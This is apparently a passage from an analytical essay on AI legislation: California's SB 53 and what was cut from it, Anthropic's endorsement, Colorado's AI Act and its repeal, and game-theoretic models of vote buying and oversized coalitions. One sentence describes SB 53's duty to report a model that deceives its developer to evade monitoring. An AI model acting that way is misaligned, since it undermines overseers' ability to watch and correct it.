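The report was valuable to a sponsor mainly because Newsom had commissioned it, so it would be hard for him to reject a bill that followed it as uninformed by evidence. In 2024 Wiener had bargained with a company over SB 1047 without knowing what terms Newsom would accept. By the summer of 2025 he had a public document that came close to stating them.

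### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or have started to. Those with revenue above $500 million have to publish a safety plan, follow it, and report on each new model's catastrophic risks when they release it. They also have to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Smaller developers only have to publish basic facts about each model. Both groups must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury.

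SB 53 requires a company to describe how it decides whether a model is too dangerous to release, but it sets no safety limit of its own and drops SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. In its findings, the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) concedes that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", which SB 1047 would have made a legal duty.

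SB 53 is stricter in one respect than SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, because it lets the state fine a large developer for breaking its own published plan even if nobody gets hurt. The August amendments to SB 1047 had ruled out such fines in most cases. Anthropic had proposed something similar in July 2024, when it wanted enforcement before harm to cover a developer's honesty and whether it kept its own promises.

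### The cuts of September 2025

An earlier version of SB 53 went further and required independent audits starting in 2030. The Assembly's privacy committee passed that version 10 to 0. In early September 2025 Wiener removed the audits, along with much else. The committee's analysts wrote that the purpose was "to address opposition concerns".

The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million per violation. One million dollars is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with full duties. Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $1 billion on computing for one model could have owed up to $100 million for a first violation that caused harm.

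The narrower definition of an incident may matter more than the fine. A company now has to report the theft of a model's weights, or the loss of control of a model, only if it results in death or injury. If thieves copied the weights and waited a year to use them, the company would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt, too late for the warning to help. Even if no one is hurt, a company must report a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, provided the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

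Other cuts affected who learns about a danger. Contractors lost their whistleblower protection, so an outside tester who reports a problem is less protected than an employee. Companies no longer have to publish risk assessments of models they use internally, and the summaries they send to the state are confidential.

A few concessions to developers give up little. SB 53 bars cities and counties from regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, which spares companies a second layer of rules without weakening the state's. The Office of Emergency Services may also accept compliance with a federal standard in place of the state's if the federal one is at least as strict. This meets part of the industry's wish for a single set of rules, and it has no effect unless Congress or a federal agency adopts such a standard.

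The recommendations of the governor's expert working group don't explain the deepest cuts to the bill. The group had stressed independent evaluation, but the bill dropped its audit requirement. The group had also warned against thresholds based on company size, but the revenue threshold for the full duties rose from $100 million to $500 million. Both changes brought the bill closer to what opponents would tolerate.

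### Anthropic's endorsement and the other companies

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, without the reservations it had expressed about SB 1047 the year before. It praised the new bill for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047 and wrote that the requirements would formalise what it and several competitors already did. It also argued that without a law, developers might cut back on safety work and disclosure to compete.

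That argument makes Anthropic's support easy to explain. A company that already publishes a safety plan has to change little under a law that requires one, and it gains if its rivals must do the same. Its endorsement is therefore decent evidence that large developers can comply with SB 53, but weaker evidence that the rules are strict enough, because a law that required more of Anthropic might not have won its support. Bannon's charge that companies want safety rules as "a moat" doesn't fit this law well, since the heaviest duties fall on established companies and a new entrant is exempt from them until its revenue passes $500 million.

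SB 53 also gave Anthropic several things that Wiener had refused it in 2024. It set a 15-day deadline for most incident reports, left contractors out of the whistleblower clauses, excluded lawful activity by the federal government from the definition of catastrophic risk, and placed no duties on companies that rent out computing power. Anthropic may not have asked for all of these again, and trade groups wanted some of the same changes.

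No other frontier developer is registered as a supporter of the bill, and none is listed under its own name as an opponent. These developers left public opposition to their trade groups. The Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Consumer Technology Association opposed the bill outright. TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and CCIA opposed it unless Wiener amended it further. The committee's analysts cautioned that some groups might not have had time to react to the latest cuts.

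The Chamber had called SB 1047 beyond repair in 2024, but in 2025 it and its partners thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements" and sent him a list of requests, including 60 days to correct a violation before any fine. They also wanted the bill to cover risky models from small developers. Newsom had made the same objection to SB 1047, but granting this request would have given start-ups that had no stake in the bill a reason to fight it.

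The Senate had passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 in the spring, when it was a bill about whistleblowers and public computing. Wiener added the safety plans and incident reports later, so that vote doesn't measure support for the rules on developers. The committee's 10 to 0 vote is better evidence, because its members voted for a version with audits and larger fines. But a committee's support doesn't guarantee the full chamber's, as Fiefia found with HB 286 in Utah. Both chambers passed the final text in September, and Newsom signed it on the 29th.

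### The concessions compared

| Concession | Who wanted it | Could they decide the outcome? | Protection lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047: no Frontier Model Division | Anthropic and others in the industry | No | A state office with no other job; an existing agency kept the main tasks |
| SB 1047: fines mainly after harm or an imminent threat | Anthropic, in a milder form | No | Fines for training a model without a plan, or for ignoring the plan |
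| SB 1047: reasonable care instead of reasonable assurance | Anthropic | No | A duty to have a plan that gives real confidence, and not only a careful one |
| SB 1047: no perjury clause | Anthropic | No | A criminal penalty for an officer who signs a false certificate |
| SB 53: no audits | Opponents of the bill | No | An outside check on whether a company follows its plan |
| SB 53: maximum fine cut to $1 million | Opponents of the bill | No | Most of the financial deterrent |
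| SB 53: fewer reportable incidents | Opponents of the bill | No | Early warning from thefts and losses of control that injure nobody |
| SB 53: full duties only above $500 million in revenue | Opponents of the bill | No | Published safety plans from developers that earn between $100 million and $500 million |

Nobody in the second column could vote on the bills or veto them, so a concession to them could help only by changing what legislators or the governor did. The governor vetoed SB 1047 despite the concessions.

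A concession that fails to save a bill can still limit the next one. SB 1047 never took effect, so the concessions removed no existing protections, but Wiener didn't bring back the Frontier Model Division or the perjury clause in 2025. It is hard for a sponsor to argue that a bill needs a provision after publicly agreeing a year earlier that the previous bill could do without it.

### Whether developer support won the signature

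One explanation for the two outcomes is Anthropic's support. In 2024, Anthropic sent Newsom a lukewarm letter about SB 1047, and three of its largest rivals opposed the bill. In 2025, Anthropic fully endorsed SB 53, and the rivals kept quiet. If Newsom was worried about driving companies out of the state, hearing a leading developer call the rules workable could have reassured him.

The other explanation is that Newsom objected to what SB 1047 would have done and would have signed a much narrower bill regardless of who endorsed it. These two cases alone can't show which explanation is right, because the bill became narrower and developer support grew at the same time. Separating the two explanations would require a strong bill with full developer support or a narrow one with none, and Newsom never had to decide on either.

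The order of events favours the second explanation. Anthropic endorsed the bill after a year in which it was narrowed, so the endorsement was partly a result of the narrowing. The number of frontier developers in favour hardly changed, even though SB 53 left out the ban on some releases, the audits and the duty to take reasonable care that SB 1047 would have imposed.

Newsom had faulted SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, but SB 53 kept the computing threshold and reserved its main duties for companies with high revenue. It therefore leaves out even more of the small, specialised models that he had said worried him. The trade groups pointed this out during the debate, quoting his working group, and he signed anyway. The most likely explanation is that he minded the threshold much less when the duties attached to it were light. Publishing a plan doesn't burden a model's "most basic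 functions" the way a legal duty of care might.

Either of two other changes by September 2025 could have tipped Newsom's decision without a developer's help. First, SB 53 carried the authority of experts Newsom had picked, and Anthropic made a point of mentioning them in its letter. Second, Congress had spent the summer fighting over whether to stop states from regulating AI at all. Newsom had written in his veto message that federal inaction would strengthen the case for a California law, and a federal attempt to forbid one may have strengthened it further.

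Anthropic's endorsement still had some value, because it countered the prediction that companies could not operate under a safety law and came from a company that would have to. But the evidence suggests that the endorsement was surplus or close to it, welcome once the bill was narrow but not enough to save the broader version.

### What New York's law adds

New York's RAISE Act, which Hochul signed less than three months after SB 53, is a third case. The legislature passed a bill resembling SB 1047, and Hochul had it cut back to something close to SB 53. Two Democratic governors in states with large technology industries refused a release ban and accepted a disclosure law, as one would expect if governors cared mainly about how much a bill requires.

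The two cases aren't independent, because Hochul copied California's wording and a second, similar law added little burden for companies that already complied with SB 53. The comparison is still useful for judging how much Wiener had to concede. New York's law has a shorter reporting deadline than California's, higher fines for repeat violations and an oversight office that SB 53 lacks. If Hochul could sign those terms, perhaps Newsom could have signed similar ones, which would mean Wiener conceded more than he needed to for the signature.

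That is less certain for the audits. Hochul's final law also requires no audits, and no governor in these three cases had to decide on a bill that required audits but had no release ban. Newsom didn't object in his veto message to the audits in SB 1047, which would have begun in 2026, four years before those Wiener dropped from SB 53, though his staff may have done so privately. Going by the public record, Wiener gave up the audits to satisfy groups that could not stop the bill, and most of those groups kept opposing it.

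## Extra votes as insurance against defection

Wiener's last concessions on SB 53 went mostly to groups that could not stop the bill. A sponsor has a better reason to make concessions for extra support from legislators, because some who promise to vote yes may not. Even Riker expected leaders who are unsure of their support to seek more than the minimum number of votes. The size of the margin depends on how reliable the promises are and whether several legislators are likely to defect at once.

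### Twenty-one votes from unreliable promises

A bill needs 21 votes to pass California's Senate. Suppose each senator who promises a yes vote keeps the promise with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If a sponsor has exactly 21 promises, all of them must hold, and the chance of that is 0.9^21, or about 11%. With 22 promises, the bill still passes if one senator defects. The chance that all 22 promises hold is 9.8%, and the chance that exactly one fails is 24.1%, so the bill passes about 34% of the time.

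| Promises | Defections the bill can survive | Chance of at least 21 votes | Gain from the last promise, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0 | 10.9% | |
| 22 | 1 | 33.9% | 23.0 |
| 23 | 2 | 59.2% | 25.3 |
| 24 | 3 | 78.6% | 19.4 |
| 25 | 4 | 90.2% | 11.6 |
| 26 | 5 | 96.0% | 5.8 |
| 27 | 6 | 98.5% | 2.5 |

A sponsor who stops at 21 promises will probably lose, even though each senator who promised is fairly dependable. The first few promises beyond 21 improve the odds a lot, but later ones add very little.

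The number of extra promises the sponsor should collect depends on how much each one weakens the law. Suppose each promise beyond 21 requires a concession that removes 5% of the law's original value. With 25 promises, the sponsor has a 90% chance of passing a law worth 80% of the original, for an average of 72%. A 26th promise barely changes that average, and a 27th lowers it. The sponsor should stop at 24 promises if each concession removes 10%, and at 27 if each removes only 2%.

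The sponsor can also try to make the existing promises firmer. If each promise holds with probability 0.95, the sponsor wins 89% of the time with 23 promises, about as often as with 25 promises that each hold with probability 0.9. An ally such as the nurses' union could therefore help by campaigning in the district of a senator who has already said yes.

### Recruits with the same weakness

These figures assume that senators decide independently, but senators often abandon a bill for the same reason. At the extreme, suppose every promise depends on the governor staying neutral, which has a 90% chance of happening. The bill then has a 90% chance of passing whether the sponsor has 21, 25 or 30 promises, so extra promises don't help. The sponsor also has less need for them than if senators decided independently.

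Most coalitions fall in between. Suppose 17 senators are certain to vote yes, and another four come from districts where an AI company is a large employer. There is a 30% chance that the company will publicly oppose the bill, in which case all four will vote no. The sponsor has 21 promises and a 70% chance of winning. The sponsor can recruit four more senators from one of three groups.

| Four recruits | Chance of winning with 25 promises |
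|---|---|
| From similar districts, leaving if the company objects | 70% |
| From elsewhere, each holding independently with probability 0.7 | 77% |
| From elsewhere, each holding independently with probability 0.9 | 90% |

The recruits in the first two rows are equally likely to defect, but those in the first row add nothing because they leave exactly when the sponsor needs them.

Many of the RAISE Act's supporters in New York were Democrats who probably shared a reluctance to override their own governor, so adding more Democrats like them wouldn't have made the threat of an override more credible. In Utah, the White House's objection to Fiefia's bill put pressure on Republicans in particular. A supporter from the other party may be better insurance than another from the sponsor's own, even if that supporter is harder to recruit and more likely to defect.

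### Votes held in reserve

Leaders in Congress can also insure against defection by having members promise to vote yes only if needed, which is easier to get than a firm commitment. Tip O'Neill, a Speaker of the House, told a story about this in his memoir. In the 1950s, Leo O'Brien, a Democrat from Albany, promised an earlier Speaker, Sam Rayburn, his vote on an offshore oil bill and regretted it when newspapers found out. Rayburn told him to sit in the front row and watch the doorkeeper, who would signal if Rayburn could do without him. O'Brien found 13 other members in the same row waiting for the same signal, and Rayburn won without O'Brien's vote.

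This arrangement takes fewer favours because a legislator who isn't called on doesn't have to anger anyone at home. Suppose a member would want 10 favours for an unpopular yes vote, and there is a 50% chance that the leader will need it. Buying the vote outright takes all 10. The leader could instead give her 3 favours for the promise and another 4 if he calls on her. That averages 5, which is enough because she has only a 50% chance of having to cast the vote. But if he does call, she gets a total of 7 favours for a vote she wanted 10 for, so she has a reason to break her word. Thomas Foley, another Speaker, complained that some members who had made such pledges disappeared when leaders needed them.

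A roll call can understate how many extra votes a leader had available. In June 1990 the House voted on a constitutional amendment to ban flag burning, which Foley opposed and which needed two-thirds of the members voting. When opponents reached the 144 votes they needed to defeat it, 124 members had not yet voted, and 91 of those then voted for the amendment. Among Democrats, 28% of those who voted before that point voted yes, compared with 73% of those who voted afterwards. Some of the later voters had probably been waiting to see whether Foley needed their votes. The final count was 254 to 177, which gave his side 33 more votes than it needed, but it may have had many more available.

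If leaders call in promises only when these will change the result, they should win narrowly more often than they lose narrowly. The record of important votes in Congress from 1975 to 1998 fits this. The president's side won about 60% of the votes on which he took a position, excluding those that needed a supermajority. But it won 26 of the 34 House votes decided by six or fewer, and in the Senate it won by a single vote 15 times and lost by one only three times. In the House, its median margin was 69 votes when it lost and 50 when it won, as one would expect if leaders release their reserve votes once defeat is clear. Leaders may also keep a bill off the floor when they expect a narrow defeat, which would produce some of the same pattern, so these figures don't establish how many reserve votes they held.

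A sponsor of an AI bill can use this method only with favours that can be delivered later. Adams can promise Dunn help with a road and withhold most of it until he needs the vote. But if he removes the audits from the bill to get Dunn's promise, he loses them even if he never calls on Dunn.

### When partners exchange votes

Defection is a bigger problem when legislators trade votes on several bills, a practice called logrolling. Take the committee of five again, with local projects that are each worth $10 million to one district and cost every district $1.2 million. Adams, Baker and Cruz agree to vote for one another's projects, and the committee considers them in that order. Once Adams has his project, he can save his district $2.4 million by voting against Baker's and Cruz's. Only three members are in the deal, so his votes defeat both projects. Baker and Cruz can foresee this, and may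 refuse to vote for Adams's project.

If Dunn joins with a fourth project, each project can lose one vote and still pass. Adams can no longer defeat Baker's project alone, so he would save nothing by breaking his word and would lose his colleagues' trust. The original three each pay $1.2 million towards Dunn's project, and come out $5.2 million ahead instead of $6.4 million. If the deal among four is safe, and a broken deal leaves everyone with nothing, the three should include Dunn whenever the deal among three has less than about an 81% chance of holding. Two members acting together could still wreck the larger deal.

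Clifford Carrubba and Craig Volden modelled exchanges of this kind in *Coalitional Politics and Logrolling in Legislative Institutions* (2000). In their model, legislators choose their chamber's voting rule knowing that they will later be tempted to cut partners out. They almost never choose a rule that guarantees either a bare majority or the inclusion of everyone, which was Weingast's explanation for near-unanimous spending bills. The resulting coalitions can be any size in between. Carrubba and Volden call them "minimally necessary", meaning just large enough to keep members cooperating. Dunn's vote isn't needed to pass any one project, but the agreement might not survive without him.

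Extra members don't remove every danger. *Generous legislators?*, another model of vote trading, shows that legislators left out of a deal may break it up by offering generous support of their own, because they bear the deal's costs and get nothing. Evans, for example, might offer Baker a vote to draw him away from the others.

### Surplus parties in governments

Most of the evidence on this theory comes from governments rather than single bills. Of the multiparty cabinets that formed in 17 European countries between 1945 and 1999, about 22% could have lost a party and still held a majority.

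Volden and Carrubba (2004), in *The Formation of Oversized Coalitions in Parliamentary Democracies*, tested five explanations against each other, using data from 24 countries between 1955 and 1998. Testing them together matters because a country with many parties, for example, might fit several at once.

| Why a government might include extra parties | Result |
|---|---|
| Bargains among the partners are hard to maintain | Supported |
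| The largest party is small and far from the centre | Mixed |
| Existing policy is far from the centre | Not supported |
| The government also needs a majority in the upper house | Not supported |
| Partners include the parties that lie between them, as Axelrod argued | Such coalitions exist, but apparently for a different reason |

Carrubba and Volden's own explanation did best in the test. That calls for some caution, although the results could have supported a rival explanation.

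Presidents don't need a legislature's confidence to stay in office, but many also include more parties in their cabinets than a majority requires. A comparison of 168 cabinets from all 18 presidential countries of Latin America, covering 1979 to 2012, gives the insurance explanation partial support. Oversized cabinets were more likely where the legislature had more parties, which makes it harder for a president to know who will stay loyal. They were also more likely early in a president's term, when the next election is far off and parties have less to gain by leaving. The president's legislative powers, such as vetoes and decrees, had the largest effect among the rules of government. Moving from the weakest president in the sample to the strongest raised the predicted chance of an oversized cabinet by 32 percentage points, perhaps because strong presidents can hold a large group together.

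Other results fit the insurance explanation less well. A wider spread of views in the legislature didn't lead to more oversized cabinets, though it should make defections more likely. Party discipline had no clear effect either, even though presidents with unruly parties have the most use for spare votes. That finding comes from monthly records from Brazil between 1989 and 2010, which were used to measure directly how often parties split in votes. Oversized cabinets in Brazil were more common when votes needed a supermajority and when the government's strength differed between the two chambers. In those cases, the extra parties aren't really insurance, because the president's bills would fail without them. Only six of the 18 countries had any oversized cabinets, so a few countries drive the results.

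A cabinet has to hold together through years of votes, whereas most sponsors of AI bills need to win only once. The evidence from cabinets therefore applies most directly to deals that Congress or a state would carry out in stages. If legislators agree to pass one side's bill this year and the other side's next year, the side whose bill passes first has Adams's reason to defect.

### After a bill becomes law

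Even a sponsor who needs to win only once may have to defend the law later. Defending it is easier in one respect, because a repeal has to get past the same veto players as a new bill. In Colorado, a repeal needs the votes of 18 of the 35 senators and 33 of the 65 representatives, plus the governor's signature, so a law's defenders can save it by denying the repeal a majority in either chamber.

A law that passes with a large majority should therefore be able to lose some supporters later and still survive. If 41 representatives vote for it, eight can change their minds or lose their seats to its opponents, and the remaining 33 can still block a repeal. But this works only if the representatives who voted for the law are also willing to fight for it and don't all change their minds together.

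### Colorado's AI Act

In 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the country. It dealt with discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, health care, schooling or a home, rather than with catastrophic risk. The law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), required developers and the companies that used their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Companies could show they had done so by, among other things, running a risk management programme, assessing each system's likely effects, and telling the attorney general within 90 days if they discovered discrimination.

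The bill first passed the Senate by 23 votes to 11. The House then amended it and passed it by 41 to 22, and the Senate approved the final version by 28 to 7. The final Senate vote was ten more than a majority, and the House vote was eight more. Nearly all the House votes in favour came from Democrats. LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2024) shows 39 Democrats and two Republicans voting for the bill, and six Democrats and 16 Republicans voting against it.

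The governor, Jared Polis, is also a Democrat, but he signed the bill "with reservations" and asked industry leaders and others to "fine tune" it before it took effect (Bloomberg Government, *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes*, 2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said his signing statement "sounded more like a veto". A week later, trade groups wrote to him that legislators had left the "overwhelming majority" of their concerns unaddressed (AFSA, *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis*, 2024). The sponsors also lacked the support of the state's main union federation, the Colorado AFL-CIO, which had testified against the bill in a House committee (Colorado General Assembly, 2024).

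Opponents of the Act tried to get it rewritten in 2025 but failed, both in the regular session and in a special session that Polis called partly for this purpose, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the privacy group EPIC. Legislators postponed the Act's start from February to 30 June 2026. Polis also publicly supported the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that Congress was considering, but the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, opposed it.

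That autumn, legislators began working with the governor's office, the attorney general's office and other interested groups on a replacement. They published a proposal on 17 March 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), though even members of the group said it needed more work.

In April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the Act. The Justice Department filed its own complaint on 24 April. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* (2026) summarises the department's claims that the Act's disclosure rules compelled companies to speak and that its duties on discrimination forced them to take race and sex into account. Weiser agreed with xAI to delay enforcement until after a ruling on the company's request for an injunction, and the court approved the agreement on 27 April.

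Legislators introduced the replacement on 1 May, and the House passed it eight days later by 57 votes to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Compliance Hub (2026), a less reliable source, reports a Senate vote of 34 to 1. Polis signed the bill on 14 May, less than seven weeks before the 2024 Act would have taken effect.

The new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. It mainly requires companies to tell people when an automated system has a real influence on an important decision about them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that people who lose out can also correct false information about themselves and ask for a human to reconsider, "to the extent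 commercially reasonable". It adds that until 2030, the attorney general generally has to give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before taking action. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Whether a larger coalition could have saved it

A thin original majority does not explain the Act's fall. Eight of the 41 representatives who passed it could have defected, and the rest could still have blocked its replacement. But only six House members voted no in 2026, and some of them may have thought even the new law was too strict. An election had changed the House's membership, but Democrats still controlled it, and turnover is unlikely to explain most of the shift in votes. Three more votes in 2024 would have given the House a majority able to override a veto, but Polis never vetoed the Act and instead waited for the legislature to change it.

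Most of the Act's supporters appear to have given way together, and they faced the same pressures. Their governor wanted a different law, employers objected to the old one, and the compliance date was approaching. Lawsuits added to the pressure, although Broadband Breakfast notes that no court had ruled on them. The strongest pressure may have come from Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader, who sponsored both laws and told reporters that the first had been "pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). If ten more Democrats had followed him in 2024, they would probably have followed him again in 2026.

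Supporters vulnerable to different pressures might have protected the Act better. Republicans had less reason to please Polis, but they would have come under pressure from the Trump administration, which treated the Act as a prime target. The Colorado AFL-CIO, a union federation, answers to neither Polis nor the administration. If the sponsors had won it over in 2024, it might have made voting for repeal politically riskier for Democrats, though nobody can know whether it would have prioritized the Act two years later.

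Rodriguez could also have built a broader coalition in 2024 by making more concessions. The 57 votes for the replacement suggest that nearly the whole House would accept a law without a duty of care or impact assessments. Such a law might have lasted if Colorado had passed it in 2024, but it would have lacked the provisions that the repeal removed.

An earlier start date might have protected the Act better than more votes. Opponents had two years to change it before any company had to comply. By May 2026 nobody in Colorado had used a right under the Act, and no company had operated under it. Once a law is in force, some people stand to lose a protection they have used, and companies that have paid to comply have less to gain from repeal. But Polis might not have signed the Act with an earlier date, because he expected legislators to use the delay to change it.

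## Extra votes as protection against industry spending

In Colorado, pressure on the AI Act's supporters came from several directions, and no single opponent planned all of it. A company or trade group trying to defeat a bill will target the supporters who are easiest to sway. Such an opponent is a rival vote buyer, which offers rewards or threatens penalties to detach members of a coalition. Groseclose and Snyder (1996) argued in *Buying Supermajorities* that a sponsor facing a rival vote buyer can often spend less on an oversized coalition than on a minimal winning one.

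### Why nine votes can cost less than five

In their model, a sponsor first offers legislators something for a yes vote. The rival sees these offers, then makes its own for no votes. Each legislator takes the better deal, and each side pays only for the votes it gets. Because the rival moves second, the sponsor has to build a coalition that the rival can't afford to break.

A lot depends on the sponsor moving first and opponents second. *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab* (Fehrler and Schneider, 2019) reports that Groseclose and Snyder thought this order suited bills that change existing law, because defenders of the status quo can wait to see what coalition the sponsor has assembled. The order also suits coalitions that must last through several sessions, since opponents then get repeated chances to attack.

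Suppose nine legislators are voting on a bill that needs five votes, and none of them cares whether it passes. A sponsor pays members to support the bill, and a rival will spend up to 60 to defeat it. If the sponsor pays five members, the rival needs to outbid the sponsor for only one, so the sponsor must pay all five 60 each, or 300 in total. If the sponsor pays six, the rival has to win over two. Payments of 30 each are then enough, because outbidding the sponsor for two members would cost the rival more than 60. With m members in the coalition, the rival has to win over m − 4 of them, so the sponsor must pay each member 60/(m − 4), for a total of 60m/(m − 4).

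| Members paid | Members the rival must win back | Payment to each | Total cost | Total cost if members six to nine dislike the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 60 | 300 | 300 |
| 6 | 2 | 30 | 180 | 190 |
| 7 | 3 | 20 | 140 | 175 |
| 8 | 4 | 15 | 120 | 205 |
| 9 | 5 | 12 | 108 | 273 |

The sponsor should make every member equally expensive to win back, an approach Groseclose and Snyder call a leveling strategy. If a sponsor splits 140 among seven members by giving four of them 26 each and the other three 12 each, the rival can win back those three for a little over 36.

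In the last column, the first five members are still indifferent, but the other four dislike the bill. The sponsor would have to pay them 10, 25, 50 and 80 respectively to make them indifferent, on top of the usual amount. Adding the sixth member saves 120 in payments to the group and costs 10. The seventh saves 40 and costs 25. The eighth would save only 20 and cost 50, so the sponsor should stop at seven, paying 20 to each of the first five, 30 to the sixth and 45 to the seventh.

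A richer rival justifies a larger coalition. With these nine members, the sponsor's cheapest coalition has five votes if the rival has less than 5 to spend, six if it has up to 37.5, seven up to 150, and eight up to 400. Above 400, the sponsor should pay all nine.

The rival in this model never spends anything. If the sponsor is willing to pay 175, the rival can't break the coalition and doesn't try. If the bill is worth only 170 to the sponsor, protecting it would cost more than that, so the sponsor gives up. Records of what an industry spent on a bill can therefore understate how much its money mattered.

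### Supporters whom nobody can buy

Suppose instead that four members believe in the bill so strongly that 60 wouldn't change their votes, and the other five are indifferent. The sponsor needs one more vote and can protect it by paying one member 60. Paying two members 30 each works equally well, because the rival would have to win back both, and so does paying three members 20 each. Each option costs 60, so extra votes no longer save money. If the extra members dislike the bill even slightly, a coalition of exactly five is cheapest.

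With three believers, extra votes help again. Paying two other members costs 120, because the rival needs to win over only one of them, while paying all six costs 72.

A correction to the theory depends on this distinction. Groseclose and Snyder had claimed that a certain condition must hold whenever a bare majority is cheapest. Banks (2000) gave a counterexample in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*. Groseclose and Snyder (2000) acknowledged the error in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions* and limited the condition to coalitions in which the buyer leaves at least one member unpaid. They added that another of Banks's results supports their main claim, that minimal winning coalitions should be rare when two sides buy votes.

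Groseclose and Snyder had also proved their results for an idealised legislature with a continuous range of members, which left some doubt about whether the results held in small legislatures. *Groseclose and Snyder in finite legislatures* (Dippel, 2012) showed that the main ones do. So the correction is narrow, and the table above doesn't depend on the faulty condition.

For an advocate without much money, the believers matter more than the correction. If every nonbeliever is indifferent, the cheapest safe coalition costs 108 with no believers. Each of the first four believers lowers the cost by 12, so four bring it down to 60. A fifth lowers it to zero, because the rival then can't stop the bill at any price it is willing to pay. An ally such as the nurses' union can't outbid an industry, but it may be able to make a legislator unwilling to sell their vote. Its persuasion is most valuable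 when it wins over the legislator who gives believers a majority.

### Bidding that continues

Groseclose and Snyder let each side make one set of offers. In *Vote Buying*, Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky (2008) let two parties in an election keep making offers in response to each other. Both parties see every earlier offer, and neither can lower an offer it has made. The bidding stops when neither side's latest offer changes who would win.

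In one version, the parties make campaign promises, which only the winner has to honour. Suppose there are three voters and offers must be whole numbers. One voter is certain to vote for party X and another for party Y, so both compete for the third, who prefers X by 2.1. Winning is worth 2.2 to X and 4.2 to Y. Y promises this voter 3, and X answers with 1, which is enough because the voter already prefers X. Y raises its promise to 4, and X raises its own to 2. Y would now have to promise 5, which is more than winning is worth to it, so X wins with a promise of 2.

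Neither party needs spare votes here. In the outcome that Dekel and colleagues consider most natural, each party buys the cheapest majority available when its turn comes. A party that loses a supporter to the other side can make a new offer.

Suppose the sponsor and the rival were bidding for the nine indifferent legislators with promises of this kind, and the bill is worth 100 to the sponsor and 60 to the rival. The sponsor would win by promising about 60 in total, the most that the rival would pay. Under Groseclose and Snyder's rules, the sponsor needs extra votes, but only because the rival bids last. A coalition that can survive that unanswered bid costs at least 108, so the same sponsor would lose.

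Dekel and colleagues also found that voters tend to receive much less in total when parties can pay them directly for their votes instead of making promises.

The Senate fight over the moratorium on state AI laws resembled continued bidding, because Senator Cruz was still looking for votes hours before the roll call. A contest is likely to be closer to Groseclose and Snyder's game when opponents have time to act after the sponsor stops making offers, as they did in the two years before Colorado's Act was due to take effect.

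### A test with students

Fehrler and Schneider tested the theory at a laboratory in Zurich. In the sessions with seven legislators, 162 students played in pairs. One student in each pair tried to change a policy, and winning was worth 300 points. The other defended the existing policy, and winning was worth 12, 60 or 180 points. The legislators were computer programs that sold their votes to the higher bidder, except that the student seeking change had to outbid the defender by a margin that was either negligible or 19.5 points. Students earned money for their points and changed opponents after every round.

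The table gives results for sessions in which the defender moved second and could see the first player's offers.

| Worth of winning to the defender | Legislators' dislike of the change | Members the first player should pay | Average number offered money | How often the first player won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.5 | 7 | 5.6 | 80% |
| 12 | 19.5 | 4 | 4.9 | 73% |
| 60 | 0.5 | 7 | 6.3 | 66% |
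| 60 | 19.5 | 6 | 3.8 | 49% |
| 180 | 19.5 | 0 | 0.7 | 0% |

The students bought more votes than they needed, and they bought fewer when the legislators disliked the change, as the theory predicts. The effect was less consistent when the defender cared more about winning: the first player made more offers to neutral legislators but fewer to hostile ones. When the legislators were hostile and the defender cared more, about a third of the first players offered nothing, although they could have won at a profit. The first players who won in this case had just over six votes on average, close to the prediction.

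Students also used leveling strategies more than 85% of the time in the first four cases, but perhaps only because equal offers are easy to make. In two other games, where three legislators favoured the change and four opposed it, leveling required unequal offers, and only about a third of the first players managed it. Leveling would be harder still for a sponsor in a real legislature, where the members all differ.

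In the games that the first player should have won, 36% of the defenders' victories came when they paid more than winning was worth to them instead of giving up. A sponsor who does just enough to deter a rational opponent may therefore leave too little margin.

Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman had objected that nothing stops an opposing lobby from approaching legislators at the same time as the sponsor. Fehrler and Schneider therefore ran other sessions in which both sides made offers at the same time. Sponsors won more often than when the opposing lobby moved second, and still often with more votes than they needed, but the theory predicted their offers much less well. The predicted number of members to pay explained 42% of the variation in offers when the opposing lobby moved second, and 10% when both sides moved together.

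In a smaller game with three nearly neutral legislators, Fehrler and Schneider could calculate what perfectly rational players would do. If the defender can see the offers, the first player should pay all three members, for a total of 5. If it can't see them, the first player should usually pay only two, at an average cost of 2.25, and accept up to a 4% chance of losing. By the same logic, a sponsor who can keep legislators' promises private needs fewer spare votes than one who has to announce them.

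The experiment tests how people buy votes when legislators are certain to sell to whoever makes the better offer. It can't show how readily real legislators would sell their votes, or what they would accept in return.

### Paying with the text of the bill

A sponsor of an AI bill often has little to offer except changes to the text, which affect every member at once. On the scale from weak rules to strict ones, the five committee members are at 90, 70, 40, 25 and 10. Suppose a member's attachment to a bill is the number of points by which they prefer it to no law, and the rival must pay 1 per point to turn a yes vote into a no. Cruz, at 40, prefers a bill at 60 to no law by 20 points, since the bill is 20 points away and no law, at 0, is 40 away.

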